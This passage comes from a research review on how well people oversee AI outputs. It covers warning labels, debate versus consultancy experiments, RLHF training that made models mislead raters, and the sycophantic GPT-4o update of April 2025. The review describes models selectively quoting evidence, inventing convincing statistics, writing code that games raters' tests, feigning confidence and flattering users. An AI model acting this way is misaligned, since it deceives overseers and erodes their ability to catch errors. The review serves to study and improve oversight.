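| Warning | Guilt, fake video | Guilt, real video | "It's a deepfake", fake video | "It's a deepfake", real video |
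|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the fake confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. The specific warning removed 63% of that increase and the general warning removed 58%, even though the specific warning did far more to convince people that the video was fake. Groups of 34 to 40 people are too small to measure the difference between the two warnings precisely.

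The general warning made viewers less willing to call Carter guilty but no more likely to say that the video was fake. It also lowered the guilt rating after the real confession. The warning seems to have made viewers more reluctant to accept video evidence of any kind, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they could make people cynical about authentic footage.

Many people who accepted that the video was fake were still influenced by it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning believed it, but 28 of those 52 still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, where a deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, 15 of the 30 people who accepted the warning still believed her confession.

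Some of these people may have been more reasonable than they look. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the answers, so accepting the warning could mean having only a suspicion. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. If it is real, Carter is certainly guilty, and if it is fake, she has no idea and puts his guilt at 50%. Her overall estimate should be:

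0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

She would be right to answer "maybe yes" to both questions. Because Carter doesn't exist, a participant might also have treated the confession as part of the experimenters' story and answered as she would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people, found the same pattern with a different kind of evidence. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Viewers who read a specific warning were still more convinced of the politician's guilt than people who saw no video. The second experiment also attacked the witness's credibility, describing her as a publicity seeker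 with fraud convictions. The warning and the attack together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Both sets of results fit older research on the continued influence effect, in which false claims often go on affecting people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. One proposed explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's account of what happened. For example, someone who discards the accusation about who drove the car has no other suspect. A rater who learns that a model's diagnosis is wrong, without learning the right one, may keep returning to it for the same reason.

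Spearing and colleagues also describe an experiment on misleading text written by AI. A general warning that AI systems can make errors did not by itself reduce the text's influence. A later correction worked better if readers had already seen the warning, and the two together eliminated the influence. The warning apparently became useful once readers had specific information to apply it to.

### Too much suspicion

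Some warnings make people reject things they should accept. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after reading that at least one was a deepfake. Only one was, but the warning led nearly half of the participants to select more than one. Just 21.6% of all participants selected the fake and nothing else. About half selected a single video, and roughly two in five of them were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so they had some ability to tell the videos apart.

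An AI label can also lower people's opinion of a text indiscriminately. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. On average, these readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a 5-point scale. The reduction was small, but it applied regardless of whether the article's claims were true.

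Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people found the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, the AI label made the adviser seem less competent but did not change how good people thought the advice was. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* reports that labels naming the source of anti-vaping adverts had no significant effect on how effective young people thought the adverts were.

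A label may change what people perceive as well as what they conclude. In *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?*, which reports preliminary results from Princeton University, Metzgar had 15 people hold spoken conversations in a brain scanner. Some partners had names like Sam and Casey and others were called ChatGPT or Gemini, but all were language models with the same instructions to pretend to be human. Participants felt more connected to the supposed humans and rated those conversations as better. Asked what differences they had noticed, they said that the chatbots repeated phrases and sounded scripted, and one participant said they could almost feel the humans pausing to think.

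With so few participants, these results are tentative, but they contrast with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. A false belief about who was speaking seems to have made these participants hear differences that the set-up gave them no reason to hear. If true beliefs can have the same effect, knowing that a model is a persuasive mimic might change how its writing strikes an overseer. It could also lead her to find faults that aren't there.

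People can underuse a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to how they see machines. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online responded too little to an AI's predictions, and traced much of this to overconfidence in their own judgment. Telling such people more about the AI's weaknesses would probably make them respond even less.

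### Teachers who let a harsh grade stand

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found no sign that teachers correct an AI grader's mistakes more readily than a colleague's, as they should if AI labels always made people more suspicious. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10, and attributed the score at random to a colleague or to an AI grader. The score was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for one who had one right and deserved 2. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade.

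| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Score too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who copied the score would have been 3 points out, so most teachers corrected at least part of the error. But they corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the distance in the colleague group. The label made no clear difference for lenient scores, though the confidence interval includes an effect of 0.30 points in either direction.

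On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade their students and doubted that it was ethical. Yet when they actually graded work in the experiment, they showed a deference that one would not have predicted from these opinions. Similarly, the participants in the cockpit simulation followed an aid that they considered less reliable than it was.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to perceived competence, arguing that teachers who saw the AI as able and responsible were more willing to let its harsh grade stand. But teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying the grades they had just given. The experiment gives better evidence that the label changed the grades than of why it did.

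### Why a label can do too little and too much

In the basic income experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy but had no significant effect on their support for the policy. Readers can use what they know about an article's author to judge its accuracy, but they decide whether the government should give everyone an income based on the arguments and their own politics, and the author's identity has little bearing on either. *From AI labels to trust* similarly reports that a label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly affect trust or willingness to share them.

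How much a reader should discount a labelled message depends on whether she can assess its content herself. If it offers an argument she can assess, the author hardly matters, so the people in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues had no strong reason to change their minds on seeing the label. If she has to take the content on trust, as with a confession or a witness statement, everything depends on the source, and ignoring the label is a serious mistake. A model's answer usually contains both kinds of content, such as a clear argument that rests on a statistic the reader can't check.

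Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias include knowing its direction and size, and knowing that an AI wrote something provides neither. An AI's grade of 5 out of 10, for example, might be too high or too low. People have to rely on their own assumptions about machines, which vary with the task, rather than on evidence about the output itself. Someone who expects a machine to sound scripted will mark down its conversation, while someone who expects it to be strict but correct may leave its harsh grade alone.

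A rater of model outputs already knows that an AI wrote every answer in her queue, so labeling them as AI-written can't help her choose between them.

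## Judges who know their adviser may be assigned the wrong answer

A rater may know that a model makes mistakes without knowing how often it is wrong on questions like the one she is judging. In consultancy experiments, one informed adviser argues for an answer picked at random from two, and the judge knows there is a 50% chance that he is arguing for the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy, although nobody has told her the odds.

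This knowledge is precise enough for the judge to give no weight to the bare fact that her adviser favours an answer, but too general for her to know whether he is misleading her this time.

### One adviser or two

Michael and colleagues needed questions that had a definite right answer but that a judge could not answer alone. They used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, choosing ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong but tempting, but never the story itself. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Because they were fiction, general knowledge was little help, and nearly all judges started by giving each answer close to a 50% chance of being right.

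At the start of a consultancy, the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was. The consultant, who had read the story, then wrote up to 1,500 characters arguing for his assigned answer, including up to 500 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge knew they were accurate, but they could still be selective. She replied with questions and a new probability, then either stopped or took a small deduction from her score to continue for another round. When she stopped, she learned the right answer.

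A debate followed the same steps but had two advisers, who argued for opposite answers and split the same total space. They wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns and could attack what the other had written. Both formats used the same logarithmic score, and a leaderboard ranked judges by their average scores.

These judges were unusually well prepared. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both advisers and judges, so a judge could know an adviser's tricks from having used them.

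| Advisers | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, judges were right significantly more often in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers consultants defended, so they could tell honest consultants from dishonest ones to some extent.

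Judges were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. In all four settings, they were overconfident when they reported confidence of 90% or more. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges were overconfident in human consultancies and underconfident in human debates.

This overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. They averaged −1.24 in human consultancies, while a judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the deductions for length explain at most about 0.2 of the difference. Before deductions, the judges' probabilities therefore scored no better than reporting 50% every time, even though 74% of their verdicts were right. Had they reported 74% confidence in every verdict, they would have averaged −0.83. Their actual average was lower because of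 confident errors, since a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3.

Judges who knew the odds, could question the adviser and got feedback after every session were still overconfident. We can't tell from the experiment how much knowing the odds helped, because every judge knew them. The comparison between formats also has weaknesses, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the four settings. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers only introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Results also depended a good deal on who was judging, since the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. The researchers added partial controls for these differences.

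### A poor liar and a better one

Surprisingly, judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 revealed when it was arguing for the wrong answer, for instance by making a good case for the right one under questioning. When it argued for the right answer, there was no deception to detect, and judges could never be sure they hadn't just missed it.

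Judges accepted 74% of GPT-4's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, compared with about 88% and 40% for human consultants. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with GPT-4 (a signal-detection d′ of about 1.8, against 1.4), but the larger difference was in how readily they accepted an answer. They sided with human consultants about 64% of the time and with GPT-4 only about 44% of the time. Some of their success against GPT-4's lies therefore came from a general reluctance to believe it, which also led them to reject about a quarter of its honest answers.

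There were only about 38 GPT-4 consultancies of each kind, so the gap between 87% and 74% could be due to chance. The model also had obvious weaknesses as an advocate. About a quarter of the text it quoted in consultancies repeated quotes it had already used, compared with 2% for human consultants. The researchers acknowledge that better prompting might have made it more persuasive.

A later paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), tested more persuasive arguments on the same kind of story questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 people as judges, kept the best 21, and collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions without giving further feedback. Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Unlike in the earlier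 experiment, consultants assigned the wrong answer lowered the judges' accuracy. Using language models as judges let the researchers vary the advisers' persuasiveness more widely. These judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

Calibration also differed from that in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were underconfident in debates, and that their confidence helped predict whether they were right. In static debates, which judges read as finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since judges could have steered the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

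### Missing evidence and persuasive style

Both teams read through the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause of wrong verdicts in consultancies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from the consultant | 52% | 74% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 11% |
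| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | no such category |
| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | no such category | 14% |

The percentages in the first study imply 25 wrong verdicts, of which about 13 involved missing evidence and two involved rhetoric. This counts against the idea that smooth writing is the main danger for an overseer. Dishonest consultants who won typically did so by quoting real sentences that seemed to support their answer and leaving out those that would have refuted it. Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than two debaters did together, about 400 characters compared with 360. By the end of an average consultancy, the judge had seen under 6% of the story, all of it chosen by a consultant who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

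Still, the tables probably understate the influence of style. The researchers worked from transcripts and, in Khan and colleagues' case, the judges' written explanations. A judge swayed by a confident tone would probably not write that down or, like many people in the anchoring experiments, even know it. Judges also had verified quotes, which are firmer evidence than style, and 81% of those who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotes.

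Khan and colleagues tested what would happen without this help, using a language model as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate with both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. So the advisers' arguments helped the wrong side, though we can't be sure they affect people the same way.

Knowing that an adviser may be dishonest is little help with missing evidence. Suppose a judge asks for passages that count against the consultant's answer and he produces none. If the answer is right, there may be none to produce. If it is wrong, a skilled consultant will hold them back. Say that an honest consultant comes up with nothing damaging 90% of the time and a dishonest one 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the chance that he is honest is now:

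0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The judge's confidence in the adviser's answer should stay close to 50%, however many supporting quotes she has read. GPT-4 in 2023 was easier to judge because it often made revealing mistakes when arguing for a wrong answer, so the absence of such mistakes was stronger evidence that its answer was right. An overseer who learned to trust her questioning by working with a clumsy model would be overconfident with a better one.

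In a debate, the job of finding the missing passage falls to an opposing debater who has read the story and wants to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that debate can beat consultancy in these experiments by bringing the judge evidence from the hidden story. The gains over consultancy have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Debates also go wrong for lack of evidence, but in their case because the honest debater presents it poorly. The honest debater failed to make good use of the story in 46% of the mistaken debates in the first study, and chose poor quotes in 67% of those in the second.

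Judges also made avoidable mistakes, even though they knew that one of the two debaters was defending a wrong answer. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In a further 8%, the judge changed her mind and stopped at once, so neither debater could challenge her new reasoning.

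### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject people tend to have stronger feelings about than the plot of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and consultants again argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

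Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it slightly lower than before, at 60.0% compared with 61.4%. The researchers report results separately for consultants who were right or wrong, and who agreed or disagreed with the judge's first answer. Combining these figures shows how often judges sided with the consultant before and after hearing from him:

| | Judge agreed before | Judge agreed after |
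|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant was wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

After three rounds of argument, in which they could ask questions, judges moved towards the consultant by 22 points when he was right and 24 points when he was wrong. Their ability to tell the two cases apart barely changed, with d′ going from about 0.58 to 0.67. The argument had mainly lowered their threshold for agreeing with him.

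The judges' confidence was also unreliable. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gave and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debates and 0.335 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would therefore have scored better by always saying 50%, as in the first study of human consultants. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they gave probabilities above 80%.

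Consultancy reduced the accuracy of judges with mainstream views by about 7 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. Much of the difference came from sessions in which the judge started out right and a wrong consultant disagreed with her. Sceptics kept their correct answer in 61% of these sessions, and judges with mainstream views in 39%. When judges started out wrong, both groups accepted correct advice about equally often. Perhaps people who distrust official health advice are also more careful with a chatbot's, but the subgroups are small, and many sessions came from the same few dozen people. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, although its advantage over consultancy among sceptics was not statistically significant.

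### Newer models and null results

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, as the adviser. Their human judges assessed statements about science and technology, such as whether laboratories have achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Each person judged only one session, and the study used no hidden text or verified quotes.

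| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |

In the consultancy group, 22.5% of people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and 20% switched the other way. The group became much more confident but no more accurate. In the debate group, 21% switched to the right answer and only 4% to the wrong one.

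The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028) but is easy to overstate, because the group happened to start below chance and so had more room to rise. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was only 9 points above the consultancy group's, and with groups of this size that gap could well be random variation. The accuracy was also low. In one debate, an adviser argued that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner, while the other pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976. On questions like this, about four in ten judges still ended up with the wrong answer. The lack of quotes that a judge could trust may partly explain why they did so much worse than judges in the story experiments.

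Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so an adviser could add little but had many chances to confuse them.

A more basic objection to the coin toss is that developers don't release models that are deliberately wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave people a model's real answers to questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

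In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each. They were right 71% of the time, less often than the model was when asked directly. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, apparently because the others trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

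The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and ten people who had only a search engine were right 73% of the time.

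Judges also reached 74% accuracy in the human consultancies studied by Michael and colleagues, well above the 50% they would have scored by always agreeing with the consultant. Here, always agreeing would have scored 75%, so 74% accuracy is no evidence that people could improve on the model by checking it.

The freelancers became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when the researchers paid $15 for each correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims made people surer of its conclusion. If so, this is another case of missing evidence, because people can confirm every sentence in an answer without learning about an exception it left out. GPT-4's list of questions might have pointed them to the exception, but experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help.

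These models are old. A current one would write better questions and make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes might be harder to find. Many of the people who realized GPT-3.5 was wrong did so by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

Assigning the adviser an answer and letting it choose one both distort the result somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. When the model chooses, it is hard for judges to do better than blind agreement. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten a modern frontier model that simply gave its preferred answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues a year later was not such a test, because its consultants argued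 for assigned answers.

### Seeing both sides and hearing them refuted

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears the case for the other answer and can compare the two cases directly, and each debater can attack the other's argument. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated these differences by varying the consultancy format in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a judge about stories the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with whoever it was reading.

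| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

The second format removes the effect of the judge's general level of trust. Suppose she gives answer A a 90% chance after reading the case for A, and answer B an 80% chance after reading the case for B. She can't be right both times, but the average still favours A:

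½ × [0.90 + (1 − 0.80)] = 0.55

If she had been 10 points more suspicious of each consultant, the average would have been the same, because only the difference between the two cases matters and her acceptance threshold does not affect it. Part of the gain from 68% to 72% may also come from having twice as much material.

Reading both cases together added another 3 points, and debate added only 2 more. Even those 2 points may not be due to refutation, because the debaters and consultants had different training. Judges were also as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge the case for the other answer, which the dishonest consultants in the earlier experiments had concealed.

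That result may reflect the debaters' weakness more than the value of refutation. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and replies from a weak debater may not be worth reading. When Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments, GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and human debaters only 2.5. Debaters' failure to respond to the other side contributed to about a fifth of the judges' mistakes in human debates.

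Having an opponent also changed what the models learned to do. Over the course of training, debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story. Consultants came to quote about 70% less, although this trend was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. They still became more persuasive. The judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to about half the time, but became no more accurate. A different judge, GPT-4o, largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most convincing but agreed much less about the consultants, so the consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

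## Raters and automated judges who score fluent answers

Arnesen and colleagues trained AI consultants that became more persuasive without making their judge more accurate. Developers run a similar risk whenever they train a language model on ratings, where the judge is either a human rater with a few minutes for each answer or a reward model used in the rater's place.

### How a rater's mistake becomes a training signal

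*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for the same answer. The oracle reward measures whether the answer is correct, which may take several experts with unlimited time to establish. The human reward is the score one rater gives under time pressure. The proxy reward is an automatic approximation of the human reward, usually from a reward model.

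Training directly raises only the proxy reward, so answers may get easier to approve without getting more accurate. Suppose a model lacks the information to answer a legal question. Raters approve its answer 30% of the time when it admits this and 60% of the time when it guesses confidently, though only 20% of the guesses are right. Training will make confident guesses more common, even though nobody meant to reward wrong answers.

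Even a slight leaning among raters can have a large effect. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human choices from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters picked that answer 54.4% of the time. If jargon were the only difference, a reward model fitted to these choices would score the jargon answer ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 higher. A rater with this preference still picks the plain answer about 46% of the time, but a language model in training gets the extra 0.18 whenever it uses jargon, so training favours jargon in every answer.

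Bharadwaj and colleagues then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), and compared how human raters and reward models trained on this collection judged them. On the jargon pairs, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. On average, people slightly disfavored answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models scored them clearly higher (0.36).

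### A disputed experiment with paid raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

The 35 reading raters saw the passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 10 programming raters were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

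| What the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted approval from judges of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on predicted approval, raters' false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. The reading raters did worse than chance.

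The raters seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more generous. Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points in the three settings, while the models' accuracy barely changed. If accuracy did not change at all, this implies that, per 100 answers, raters approved 8 to 14 more wrong ones and between 5 fewer and 1 more right ones, depending on the setting. If they had only lowered their threshold for approval, they would have approved more of both.

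Each rater had practised on ten items, and the researchers had dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model as the untrained one. Reading raters used their full three minutes in both cases, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test a rater thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test the rater tried.

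The experiment is weaker evidence about the raters' confidence. A programming rater earned $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for saying she was unsure. A rater with no idea of the answer could expect $5 from claiming certainty, so the payments encouraged overconfidence. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities.

A more serious dispute concerns the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports problems in the experiment's code. The software cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, or roughly a page, when the average passage ran to about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument,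 so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell. Their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason step by step. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

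They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, the pattern did not return, although accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have affected the pattern.

The original researchers replied that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because human raters with little time cannot check a long document either. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. Their reply describes some raters reasonably well, but the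 paper had presented its method as ordinary practice without mentioning either restriction, and its own human raters could see the passage.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting based on chatbot users' preferences. They did not test the setting that produced the 24.1-point figure, although its reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming setting, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the human study.

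Their criticism therefore applies more to why the answers became persuasive than to how they affected people. Raters who could consult the whole passage still accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models misled raters far less, so these results don't show that RLHF normally has this effect.

### Confident and flattering answers

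Raters can prefer a style of answer even when they know a machine wrote it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) showed university students pairs of answers that an AI monitor had flagged as deceptive. The students knew that a model had written the answers and that these might contain inconsistencies, but not that the monitor had flagged them. They said which answer in each pair was more likely to influence their thinking.

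The researchers had also asked the models how firmly they could defend each answer, which the researchers call commitment. Leaving out ties, students chose the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons, or 79% (95% confidence interval 64% to 89%). Only 15 students made these choices, some more than once, so the interval understates the uncertainty. The two answers in each pair also came from different versions of a model, one with extra training on unethical answers, and may have differed in other ways that made one more appealing. The students were also predicting their own susceptibility, which people in the anchoring experiments did badly.

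The commitment an answer expressed was a poor guide to whether the model rated it as true. When the researchers told one model to give false answers with maximum certainty, its deceptive answers on one set of questions averaged 0.85 for commitment, but the model's own probability that they were correct averaged 0.05. A rater who sees only the answer sees the expressed certainty and not the low probability. Asking separately for the probability helped identify deceptive answers from two models, even when nobody had told them to lie. It failed for some models that had been trained to give specific false answers, because they rated those answers as probably true.

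An AI's confidence is useful to an overseer if it varies with accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers made an AI partner hedge on exactly the turns where it was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%. Their d′, which measures how well they told correct turns from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance of correct and wrong turns fell by similar amounts, and neither change was statistically significant.

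The evidence on flattery is less uniform. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. However, they were judging replies to somebody else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy. It is easier to be detached about praise for a stranger than about praise for oneself, which is often what a user is judging when she clicks the thumbs-up button under a reply.

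None of these studies told a random half of the raters to ignore style, so they can't show whether that instruction helps people. In the anchoring experiments, an arbitrary number still influenced students who had been told to resist it. Raters face a harder task, because some features of style carry information. A clear structure can make an answer more useful, and a hedge can be a good reason to look something up.

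### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

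OpenAI's staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Experienced employees chat with each new model before launch to see how it behaves, but none explicitly reported sycophancy in this one. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

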